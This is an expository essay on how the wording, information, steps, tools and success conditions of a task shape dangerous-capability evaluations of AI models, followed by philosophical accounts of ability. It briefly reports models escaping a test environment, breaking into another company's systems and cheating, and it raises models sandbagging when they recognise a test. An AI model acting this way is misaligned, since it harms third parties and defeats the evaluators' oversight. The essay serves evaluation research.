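# How the specification of a task changes dangerous-capability evaluation results for AI models

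## What dangerous-capability evaluations test and what a task specification contains

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The harms include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Developers need these tests because a model picks up its abilities from training on a great deal of data, and they find out afterwards what it can do.

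*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it tends to do, especially whether it would use harmful abilities. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including exploiting software vulnerabilities, deceiving people, helping to build weapons and escaping onto other computers. It advises developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that it misbehaves. By that rule, a model does not pass a dangerous-capability evaluation by refusing a harmful request, because the refusal is evidence about its safeguards rather than its abilities.

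*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Carter Musheno, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. A model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges or fissile material, so it helps a lone novice little, but it may help a state that already has a nuclear industry a good deal. Evaluators therefore need a threat model, which is an account of who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, requires a threat model to define "dangerous capability".

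Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model. Evaluators identify the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, the developer acts, for instance by holding back the release or by stopping training until it has dealt with the risk. A proxy task is a safer or cheaper task that stands in for the harmful one. For example, evaluators can't let a model attack a real hospital's network, so they build a practice network and test whether the model can break into it.

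As a harmless example, suppose a company wants to know whether a model could move its whole billing system from one programming language to another. It first asks the model to rewrite a 300-line Python program in Go. The program reads a library's loan records and prints the overdue books with their fines. This small job is a proxy for the large one. Failure on the small job rules out success on the large one only if nobody could do the large job without being able to do the small one, which is Barnett and Thiergart's condition for a valid proxy. The condition fails if there is another way to do the large job. For example, a model that cannot translate a line of Python might still deliver a working billing system by leaving the old code running and adding a new interface to it.

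Results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Early evaluations could be fairly informal about this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described them as largely a matter of defining an undesirable behaviour and then using bespoke techniques to try to draw it out of the model. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many evaluators also treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions. Models that write code and carry out long jobs with tools need more elaborate tests, which leave more choices to the people who design them.

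### Who runs the evaluations, and what depends on the results

Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). Shevlane and colleagues considered internal testing irreplaceable because a developer's staff know how the model was made and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. They also wanted outside researchers and auditors to run their own tests. Outsiders sometimes know things the developer does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of classified subjects, where a company may lack both the data and the expertise.

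Independent groups have tested models before release for some years. In its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, alongside the American and British government institutes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving assessors at Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its unreleased models, source code and training data. Most of that work concerns alignment and monitoring rather than dangerous capabilities. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticized the assessors' "very narrow scopes" and their lack of access to the company's internal messages.

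Government testing is uneven. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported in November that the American centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. CAISSI still helps to build tests, and with the company Scale AI it produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem is meant to measure, among other things, a novice's uplift, meaning how much better a novice does at a task with a model than without it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework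 for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the White House had not published the text.

Shevlane and colleagues named four kinds of major decision that rest on these evaluations: whether to train a model or continue training it, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders about it, and how tightly to guard it against theft. Developers also use tests of present models to judge the next ones. They look for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and treat the absence of these as permission to continue. For any of these purposes, someone has to decide what result would be bad enough to act on. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sensibly advises developers to define and agree on such thresholds while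 they design the evaluation, to prevent arguments once the results are in. This advice would also apply to the rest of the task.

### The five parts of a task specification

A task specification is everything that fixes what evaluators test. It has five parts: the stated goal, the information given, the division into steps, the tools and budget, and the success condition. A change to any one of them can turn a failure into a success with the same model, and the library program is small enough to show how. (The mishaps below are invented, and today's leading models would find the job easy. The differences between Python and Go are real.)

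The wording of the stated goal can change the result. The evaluators ask the model to "rewrite this program in good modern Go", and the model also tidies the layout of the overdue list. The evaluators compare the old and new output line by line and record a failure, although they never told the model to keep the output identical. Had they asked for a Go program that prints exactly what the Python program prints, the same model might well have left the layout alone.

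The information a model is given can matter just as much. The library charges 25 cents a day, so the fine for a book ten days late is $2.50, which the program rounds to whole dollars. Python's standard rounding function gives $2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but Go's usual one rounds them away from zero and gives $3. A model translating the program from Python to Go may miss this difference if it sees only the source code. If it also gets a sample loan file with the correct output, it has a chance to notice the discrepancy and use the Go function that rounds halves to even.

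Evaluators can also choose whether to give the model the whole job or divide it into steps. For example, they could tell a model translating a program to list the program's functions, translate them one by one, test each, and then join them. Giving a model the intermediate steps instead of only the final goal is called subtask guidance. A weak model that cannot keep track of the whole job may still complete every step. Part of the credit for that success belongs to whoever wrote the plan. Whether this matters depends on the threat model, since an expert attacker can write a plan but a novice may not be able to.

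A task specification also sets the model's tools and budget. The Go compiler rejects a program that imports a library and never uses it, so a model working without a compiler can fail because of one leftover line. With a compiler, it can read the error message, delete the line and try again. Models usually get such tools through a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a procedure to follow. The budget limits the attempts, computing time, text and money the model can use. A model that would have got the program right on its third attempt fails if the evaluators allow only two.

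The success condition is the rule that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. A Python dictionary keeps entries in the order the program added them, but a Go program that loops over a map, the nearest equivalent, gets them in no fixed order. The new program may therefore list the right books and fines in the wrong order. It fails if the evaluators require identical output, but passes if they sort both lists before comparing them. The condition can also be too lenient. If the evaluators check only that the program compiles, a program that prints nothing will pass. Similarly, Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that evaluators who check only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

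Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, divide the same ground more finely. They separate the prompting technique from the data that goes into the prompt, and the criteria for a good answer from the metric that turns those criteria into a number. They note that either the system or a person may set the intermediate steps. Tools and budget they file under the subject of the test, as part of its "operational context", and not under the task. That has a useful consequence. A model with a compiler and a model without one become two different subjects, and nobody would expect a result for one to hold automatically for the other. (Formal definitions of capability meet the same difficulty when they state the background conditions under which a model counts as able.)

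Specifying a task overlaps with eliciting a capability. Shevlane and colleagues count the search for "creative new task specifications" as an elicitation technique. Apart from further training, which changes the model itself, most ways to get a better performance involve changing one of the five parts of the specification. Changes to the success condition need particular care, because loosening it can raise the score without improving the performance.

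### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A single working Go program shows that the model can do the job, provided the success condition is sound. A failure shows only that the model failed on this attempt, under this specification. An inability claim, the claim that a model cannot do a certain thing, also covers attempts that nobody made, such as those with the compiler, the sample file or clearer instructions. Yet people often need an inability claim to argue that a model is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart find this claim implicit in the standard procedure, where evaluators who cannot get good performance on the proxy tasks conclude that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability. It is also a premise of many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

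Repeating a task several times can still miss a capability. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all of its first ten attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Someone who can make a hundred attempts will almost certainly see it succeed at least once.

A success counts only if it is valid. According to Musheno, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment, broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score earned this way is useless as a measure of the intended tasks, though the models' behavior is alarming.

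*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and so on the precautions needed, but not an upper bound. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, and a model that fails a task might succeed with more training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with it. A model may also learn a missing skill from material that a user gives it, so even failure on every component of a task does not rule out success on the whole task. Barnett and Thiergart regard this as a limit of any approach that measures capability by observed behaviour, one that more thorough testing cannot remove.

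They still consider a model's failures useful as evidence about misuse. To show that people will not get a harmful result out of a model, evaluators don't need to find its true limit. They only need to do better than the attackers. Let *A* contain every way an attacker could use the model, with all the prompts, tools, budgets and extra training available to the attacker, and let *E* contain every way the evaluators have covered. If *A* lies wholly inside *E*, and the model failed throughout *E*, it will fail for the attacker too.

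Evaluators can enlarge *E* by using versions of the model without safety training, or by training a version specifically for the dangerous task. The developer can keep *A* small by giving the public only monitored access. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or someone steals them, attackers can do nearly everything that evaluators can. Evaluators can probably outdo an amateur attacker, but a state may have experts and money that evaluators cannot match, and its real abilities are secret.

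Barnett and Thiergart were less worried about well-equipped attackers using models below human level, because such attackers might find it easier to do the work themselves, unless the model made attacks cheap enough to automate at scale. This argument is now less reassuring in cybersecurity, where Musheno describes models that find and exploit vulnerabilities faster and at a larger scale than teams of human experts can. Such capabilities give states a strong reason to invest in elicitation.

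The reply therefore holds only under certain conditions, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart judged that actual evaluations did not meet them. *E* can never contain every prompt and every tool, so evaluators have to argue that the model would do no better with the set-ups they left out than with the ones they tried. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart therefore want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the validity of the proxy tasks and the adequacy of elicitation, and to have outside experts review the justifications. If a justification fails, they want development to stop, even if the tests found nothing alarming. This rule is severe, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model lacks a capability.

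None of this applies easily to a model that causes harm without human direction. The comparison with human attackers does not help in that case, because the model might use abilities that evaluators failed to elicit, or might recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Evaluators would need to elicit performance close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify a claim that they have done so.

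## Philosophical arguments on how the description of an act affects ability

Claims of inability depend on the word "cannot", and philosophers disagree about what it means. One difficulty is that the same act can be described in many ways, and a person may seem able to do it under one description but not under another.

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In her example, a man moving a pump handle up and down is pumping water, contracting certain muscles and tapping out a rhythm, all with the same movements. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reason, applies to it. The man can give a reason for pumping water, so his action is intentional under that description. If asked why he is tapping out the rhythm, he may reply that he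 didn't know he was, in which case he is not doing that intentionally. Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves.

Donald Davidson brought descriptions into the analysis of what people can do. On his 1973 account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person can do *x* intentionally under a description *d* if, given desires and beliefs that rationalise *x* under *d*, she does *x*. Desires and beliefs rationalise an act when they give the person a reason for it. For example, a man working a pump handle wants water and believes that working the handle will bring it up. This gives him a reason to pump water but none to tap out a rhythm, even if he is doing both. So whether he can intentionally do what he is doing has to be asked separately for each description.

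### Effective and transparent ability

*Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) starts from a standard theory in linguistics on which "can" expresses possibility. "Hydrangeas can grow here" is true if the climate, the soil and the other relevant facts are compatible with hydrangeas growing here. Philosophers describe this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A world is accessible if it matches the actual world in the facts that the speaker holds fixed. On this theory, someone can do a thing if she does it in at least one accessible world.

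The case of Maisy is a problem for the theory. She wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. Most people would say that she can't open it. But she has working fingers, so she can dial those ten digits, and there is an accessible world in which she does and the safe opens. The theory therefore implies that Maisy can open the safe. The case of Cyril, who doesn't know the first ten digits of π, raises the same problem. He can pronounce "three, one, four" and the rest in the right order, but it seems false that he can recite the first ten digits of π.

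Schwarz thinks both answers about Maisy are right, because "can" has two readings. Someone can do a thing *effectively* if she can do something that amounts to it, whether or not she knows it does. She can do it *transparently* if she can do it by deciding to do it under that description. Maisy can open the safe in the effective sense but not in the transparent sense. We normally hear the transparent reading in her case because nearly everyone can turn a dial, which makes the effective reading trivial.

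Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. On the effective reading, he can play Eddie's favourite piece, and this is far from trivial because few people can play the sonata. But if we asked him to play "Eddie's favourite" without naming it, he wouldn't know what to play.

The effective reading is the natural one for Usain Bolt's record. People who say that Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds mean that he can run a race that turns out to take that long, not that he can choose 9.58 over 9.57 or 9.59 and then produce it.

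Someone who cares only about the outcome may need to worry about effective ability. Suppose a thief who knows the combination to a safe gives Maisy the ten digits and tells her only to dial them. She opens the safe without knowing beforehand that dialling them will do so. Maisy could dial the digits all along, and lacked only the knowledge that the thief supplied. The safe's owner was therefore at risk even though, on the transparent reading, it was true that Maisy could not open the safe.

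Schwarz first gives conditions for the two readings that apply to a person facing a particular choice. They refer to her volitional state, meaning roughly her intention or her settled desire to act. If φ stands for any act, such as opening the safe, the conditions are:

- *S* can φ effectively if and only if some available change in her volitional state would cause her to φ.
- *S* can φ transparently if and only if some available change in her volitional state would cause her to φ, and she knows that it would, provided that φing is under her volitional control.

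An act is under a person's volitional control if some available change in her volitional state would cause her to do it. The word "available" excludes intentions she is in no position to form. For example, someone with a severe fear of spiders may be unable to form the intention to pick one up.

Maisy has the effective ability to open the safe because she could form the intention to dial 448-961-5237, and this would cause her to open it. She lacks the transparent ability because she doesn't know which of ten billion possible intentions would work. Schwarz describes what she lacks as "plain old information". If we tell her the combination, she gains the transparent ability at once, although her fingers and the safe haven't changed.

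The proviso about control is needed for cases like Dotty's. She is in a room with one door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She can open the door, and there seems to be no sense in which she can't. But she doesn't know that deciding to open it would cause her to open it, since she thinks nothing would. She does know that *if* opening the door is in her power, deciding to open it will cause her to open it. Now suppose there are three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a locked one sets off an alarm and locks the unlocked one too. Dotty can still leave in the effective sense, since she could pick the right door by luck, but not in the transparent sense, because she doesn't know what she would have to do to get out, even on the assumption that she can.

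Schwarz arrives at the knowledge condition by thinking about obligation and advice. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, we still wouldn't blame Maisy for leaving it shut. Advising her to open it would be useless, but advising her to dial 448-961-5237 would be useful. Dotty, however, could follow the advice to open the door. The transparent sense of "can" covers the acts we could sensibly tell someone to do, under the description we would use to tell her.

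Schwarz's account may also improve on Davidson's here, because its test depends on what Maisy actually knows. Davidson's test concerns what a person would do given suitable desires and beliefs. If these can include the belief that 448-961-5237 is the combination, Maisy passes even though she doesn't believe this.

Later in the paper, Schwarz generalises the transparent condition to fit the theory of possible worlds. *S* can φ transparently if, in at least one accessible world, she φs as a result of a volitional state that warrants the belief that she will φ, again provided that φing is under her control. The warrant must come from the decision, not from new information. Suppose a brain scanner signals to Maisy whenever she forms an intention that would open the safe. She would know she was about to open it, but we would still say that she can't open it.

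This condition doesn't depend on skill. Betsy is a novice who can barely hit a dartboard, so she normally lacks the transparent ability to hit the bullseye. But Schwarz thinks she has that ability for a particular throw if a time traveller has told her that the throw would hit the bullseye.

### Kenny's darts

In the 1970s Anthony Kenny argued that ability isn't a kind of possibility. One of his arguments, as Santorio tells it in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, concerns a darts player called Clem, who reliably hits the board but can't control which part of it she hits. So it seems true that she is able to hit the top half or the bottom half of the board, but false that she is able to hit the top half, and also false that she is able to hit the bottom half.

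Possibility doesn't behave like this. If ◇ means "it is possible that", even the weakest standard logic of possibility contains the principle

◇(*A* or *B*) → (◇*A* or ◇*B*).

Let *A* be Clem's hitting the top half of the dartboard and *B* her hitting the bottom half. If "*A* or *B*" is possible, there is an accessible world where the dart lands in one half or the other. If it lands in the top half there, *A* is possible, and if it lands in the bottom half, *B* is possible. Therefore, if being able to do something just meant doing it in some accessible world, Clem would have to be able to hit the top half or able to hit the bottom half.

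Schwarz replies that the principle holds for effective ability but fails for transparent ability. Clem can effectively hit the top half, since she can make a throw that lands there, and she can effectively hit the bottom half for the same reason. Transparent ability depends on what her decision to throw gives her good reason to believe. It gives her good reason to believe that the dart will land in one half or the other, but not to believe that it will land in a particular half. So there are accessible worlds where she transparently hits the board, but none where she transparently hits a chosen half.

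The paper gives this reply to another of Kenny's examples, in which you can draw a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack but can't draw a red one on request. In *Ability and Possibility*, a blog post announcing the paper, Schwarz confirmed to a reader that the same reply works for the darts example.

This answer lets Schwarz keep the simple idea that "can" expresses possibility, but he has to suppose that context can restrict what counts as doing the act. Other examples give this some support. Tallulah's left arm is paralysed, so we say that she can't move it, although she could lift it with her right hand as she would lift a cup. A child who can press piano keys can't yet "play the piano", because we mean playing it reasonably well. Schwarz considers several ways that language might produce these restrictions, but doesn't choose between them.

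### What would happen if she tried

A much older approach is the conditional analysis, which goes back to David Hume and which G. E. Moore developed in 1912. It holds that *S* can φ if and only if *S* would φ if she tried. (There is now a version for machine learning models.) The analysis implies, in line with the usual view, that Maisy can't open the safe, because she would almost certainly fail if she tried. It also explains why we don't say that a poor darts player can hit the bullseye.

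Keith Lehrer described a case in which the condition holds but the ability is missing. He imagines being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would. But he can't bring himself to choose it, so Lehrer concludes that he is unable to touch one.

Luck causes a similar problem. Suppose that if Maisy tried to open the safe, she would happen to dial the right combination, 448-961-5237, first. The conditional analysis then implies that she can open it, which seems wrong. Schwarz makes the same point in a later post on ability, using an example in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts. You don't know which shaft they are in, and you can block only one shaft against the rising water. Suppose they are in shaft A, and that if you tried to save all ten, you would block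 A just because you like the letter. The conditional analysis then implies that you can save them.

The missed putt is a counterexample in the other direction. A good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. It is therefore false that she would have holed it if she had tried, yet she presumably had the ability to hole it. A defender of the analysis can reply that she had the ability to sink putts of this kind but wasn't in a position to sink this one. That reply may answer the putt example, but it doesn't answer Lehrer's example of the sweets.

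People can do some things only if they don't try to. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, give the example of David, who can breathe normally for the next five minutes. If he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and fail to breathe normally.

To deal with such cases, they propose the *act conditional analysis*: *S* can φ if and only if there is some practically available action *A* such that, if *S* tried to do *A*, she would φ. *A* need not be φ itself. David can breathe normally, for example, because he would do so if he tried to get on with some work. Suppose a golfer called Jones aims to the left of a tree and misses the green because of a freak gust of wind. He was still able to make the shot if he would have reached the green by aiming to the right. On this analysis, Lehrer's sweet-hater is unable to take a red sweet, because we don't treat taking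 one as practically available to him.

Much depends on which actions count as practically available. As a rule of thumb, Mandelkern and colleagues treat an action as practically available if the person could reasonably settle on it in view of the goal of φing, or of not φing. She can do so only if she knows that the action is a way to achieve that goal, given some description of her situation.

They test the rule on Lizzie, who is on a plane that is falling fast. One of a hundred buttons on the console turns on the autopilot, and the rest ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot. If Lizzie answers "I can!" without knowing which button is right, the crew will have good reason to be angry with her. But a bystander who knew that the right button was the seventh could truly say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot, since she only has to press that button.

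Mandelkern and colleagues explain the two answers by two ways of describing Lizzie's situation. On the *subjective* reading of "can", the description contains only what Lizzie knows, so pressing the seventh button is not practically available as a way to turn on the autopilot, and her claim is not clearly true. On the *objective* reading, the description contains all the relevant facts, so pressing the seventh button is a way to turn on the autopilot, and she can turn it on. "Ought" has a similar pair of readings, since what a person ought to do given all the facts may differ from what she ought to do given what she knows.

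The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that practical availability is itself a notion of ability, or close to one. If we ask why a sweet is practically available to most people but not to Lehrer, it is tempting to answer that most people are able to choose it. Mandelkern and colleagues foresee the charge of circularity and say they want to clarify how we use "can", not to define it in terms unrelated to ability.

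### Two explanations of the ambiguity

Maisy at the safe and Lizzie at the console are in much the same position, and both accounts allow two readings of the claim that they can succeed. Mandelkern and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to information, because we can describe the agent's situation with or without the facts she doesn't know, whereas Schwarz attributes it to the act, because we can count accidental openings of the safe or leave them out.

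Schwarz gives three arguments against the explanation from information. First, Dotty's transparent ability to open the door depends on whether the door is locked, even if neither she nor the person talking about her knows whether it is. Second, new information in an if-clause can change what a person ought to do in the subjective sense, but it doesn't seem to make it true that Maisy can open the safe. "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" sounds to him as false as the plain claim that she can open it. Third, he finds that "ought" has effective and transparent readings as well as objective and subjective ones. If some rule requires Maisy to dial those digits, then in one sense she ought to open the safe, though the rule doesn't mention safes.

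The Dotty argument seems the weakest of these. The act conditional analysis already lets outside facts matter, because what would happen if Dotty tried the door depends on the door. The if-clause argument is harder to answer, though it relies on how Schwarz hears a single sentence, and others may hear it differently.

The two accounts also differ on luck. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine an expert, Smith, and a small child, Susie, throwing darts that are slightly heavier than usual, which neither of them knows. Objective ability requires skill but not knowledge, so Smith is able to hit the bullseye, since he only has to allow for the weight. Susie is not, because no action would clearly produce a bullseye if she tried it. She might hit the bullseye, but that possibility isn't enough for objective ability. Effective ability may require neither skill nor knowledge. Schwarz says that even Betsy,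 his novice, can effectively hit the bullseye, because it is in her power to make a throw that lands there.

### General, specific, simple and intentional ability

The reply on behalf of the golfer distinguished general ability from specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racket and a ball, and nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from any court and has no racket. She still has the general ability to serve from her training, but no opportunity to use it.

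Mandelkern and colleagues explain general ability in terms of specific ability. A person has the general ability to φ if they have the specific ability to φ in a suitable proportion of normal situations. That proportion varies with the task. For example, the basketball player Stephen Curry can make difficult three-point shots even if he misses at least half of them.

Schwarz doubts that "can" has just one general sense. "Charley can play the piano" may mean that he has learned to play, even if he is on an Arctic expedition with no piano. A speaker may or may not take a broken arm to make the sentence false. If Charley has a disability and the question is which instruments he could take up, the sentence can be true even if he has never had a lesson. The speaker holds different facts fixed in each case.

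A person can have a general ability without being able to exercise it in a wide range of conditions. Usain Bolt had the general ability to run 100 metres in under ten seconds, even though he couldn't do it when he had just woken up, had just eaten or was sitting on a plane. Simon Kittle calls an ability *local* if a person can exercise it only in a narrow range of circumstances, and *global* if she can exercise it in a wide range. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court, without wind or distractions, has a general ability that is very local.

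Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, since she did roll it. She didn't have the intentional ability, because she couldn't control how the die landed. Philosophers disagree about how much control an intentional ability requires, and it may be a matter of degree.

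Simple ability resembles Schwarz's effective ability, and intentional ability resembles his transparent ability, though he defines his two kinds by what the agent could bring about and what she has reason to believe. Both distinctions are independent of the one between general and specific ability. If Maisy memorises the combination to a safe and goes on holiday, she has a general transparent ability to open it, but no specific ability to open it while she is at the beach. If she stands in front of the safe without knowing the combination, she has a specific ability to open it, but only an effective one.

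### Lucky success and the meaning of "unable"

If Susie hits the dartboard by sheer luck, her success doesn't show that she was able to hit it. Santorio accepts this, but he notices that "unable" seems to follow a different rule. It sounds contradictory to say that Susie is unable to hit the dartboard on this throw but will hit it, by sheer luck. So we appear to accept two principles:

- "*S* will φ" does not imply "*S* is able to φ".
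- "*S* is unable to φ" implies "*S* will not φ".

In ordinary logic, the principle that being unable to φ implies not φing conflicts with the principle that φing does not imply being able to φ. The first principle implies that anyone who φs is not unable to φ. If "not unable" means "able", then anyone who φs is able to φ, which contradicts the second principle.

Santorio's solution is that some ability claims are neither true nor false. They carry a presupposition, something that a sentence and its denial both take for granted. For example, "Ben knows that Clem won" and "Ben doesn't know that Clem won" both presuppose that Clem won. "*S* is able to φ" presupposes, roughly, that either *S* doesn't φ or some state of *S* is causally sufficient for her φing, given suitable background conditions.

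He spells out causal sufficiency with a small model of an expert darts player, Ava. Each variable has the value 1 for yes or 0 for no. *I* stands for Ava's intention to throw, *M* for a correct throwing movement, *C* for favourable conditions, such as the absence of sudden gusts, and *T* for hitting the target. The equations are

*M* = *I* and *T* = min(*C*, *M*).

If conditions are favourable (*C* = 1) and Ava intends to throw (*I* = 1), she makes the right movement (*M* = 1) and hits the target (*T* = 1), so her intention is sufficient for a hit in those conditions. A novice's movement also depends on luck, which we could add as a variable *L*, so that *M* = min(*I*, *L*). He may intend to throw in favourable conditions and still miss because *L* = 0.

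Susie hits the dartboard in some accessible worlds, but no state of hers is sufficient for the hit, so the presupposition fails. It is neither true that she is able to hit the board nor true that she is unable to. "Unable" is true only if she doesn't hit the board in any accessible world. Since the actual world is always accessible, she won't hit the board if she is unable to. Both principles still hold, because "not unable" no longer means "able".

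On this view, it is hard to establish that someone is unable to do something. A person who has watched Susie miss the board fifty times can reasonably refuse to say that she is able to hit it, but can't justifiably say that she is unable to if a lucky hit remains possible. Schwarz reports in *Santorio on being neither able nor unable* that Santorio built a further theory around this observation in 2024.

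The model also helps with Kenny's puzzle, since Clem's intention to throw is enough for hitting the board but not for hitting a chosen half. It doesn't require decisions or attempts, so it also covers objects, such as steel that is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia uses "ability" only for agents and their actions.

### What philosophers still dispute

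Not everyone accepts that there is a sense of ability that requires control. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a recent objection to this idea, a 2024 paper by Matthew Mandelkern, a proponent of the act conditional analysis. Schwarz, who defends such a sense, admits that the longer he thinks about sentences such as "Maisy can open the safe", the more inclined he is to call them true. He suggests that once we have counted accidental successes, it is hard to go back to excluding them.

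Philosophers also disagree about whether ability requires reliability. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defends a "success view". In a simplified form, an agent has the ability to act in a certain way if she does so in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Abilities then come in degrees, and the context determines how much success is enough. Schwarz requires only one accessible world in which the agent succeeds in the right way. He argues that people with a transparent ability usually do succeed reliably, because the knowledge they rely on stays the same from one situation to the next. For example, someone who knows the first ten digits of π can recite them in any weather. But because of cases like Bolt's sprint, he doesn't make reliability part of what "can" means.

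Lehrer's sweets example is also disputed. In his 2020 paper, Schwarz treated a severe phobia as something that may make a person unable to pick up a spider. In a later post, he wonders whether phobias remove abilities. A parent who "can't" come to a meeting because she has to collect her children from school is able to come, but the downside is too great. Perhaps a phobia only increases the downside of picking up a spider. If so, the conditional analysis correctly implies that Lehrer is able to take a sweet, and one of the best-known counterexamples to it fails.

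Before Maisy dials anything, it seems right to say she can't open the safe. But if she then opens it by luck, it sounds odd to say that she wasn't able to open it but did. According to Santorio, David Boylan concludes that success implies ability when we speak of the past, but not of the present or future. Santorio and Schwarz suspect that the oddity comes from how verbs such as "was able to" work in the past tense, and that it tells us little about ability.

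## Definitions of capability for machine learning models

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis of human ability to models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It is unclear whether a language model ever tries to do anything, so they have to explain what trying could mean for one. Before doing so, they set out what evaluators must decide to run a test.

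### From a capability to a test

Their running example is whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test him, someone has to choose vases and decide what counts as a right answer. This choice of test items and success conditions to represent a capability is an operationalisation. Each vase is a *query*, and Kevin succeeds on it if his verdict matches what the testers already know. For the capability of adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the success condition is that the model outputs the sum, 57.

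A poor choice of queries makes the result useless, however well Kevin does. If the testers use vases from the Yuan dynasty, his verdicts are evidence of how well he judges Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Harding and Sharadin also want tests to resemble the conditions of actual use. A model that will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies should be tested mostly on those. Partly for this reason, they don't define a capability as a good score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of queries with a rule for combining the results. Most capabilities also have no benchmark, and some may never have a good one. For example, nobody can specify in advance what a successful scientific discovery would look like.

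To test a language model, evaluators need a *prompting strategy*, a rule that turns each query into an input the model can process. One strategy turns the query (23, 34) into "What is 23 + 34?" and another turns it into "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model may do better with one than with the other. Harding and Sharadin count the prompting strategy among the *background conditions*, the circumstances of the test. For Kevin, these include the lighting and how long he may look at each vase.

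Evaluators also have to decide what counts as part of the model and what counts as a background condition. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. To get text out of this function, developers add a tokenizer, which cuts the input into tokens, and a procedure for choosing the next token from the scores. A commercial product may also have hidden instructions, content filters and tools. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely a matter of convention. If a feature stays the same in every evaluation, evaluators may as well count it as part of the model.

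They add that a sufficiently complex scaffold, such as one that chains together many calls to a language model, makes a new model. Further training also makes a new model, because it changes the function's parameters. But if very little training brings out an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

Counting a model with an elaborate scaffold as a new model can make an inability claim true but useless. Suppose a model fails every test with a simple scaffold, and somebody then builds an elaborate one with which it succeeds. The claim that the old model couldn't do the task would still stand, even though people could do the task with just that model and some software. A developer who relies on an inability claim to justify a release should therefore make that claim cover the scaffolds that people could build, whether or not they would count as new models.

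### One trial, and what can hide a competence

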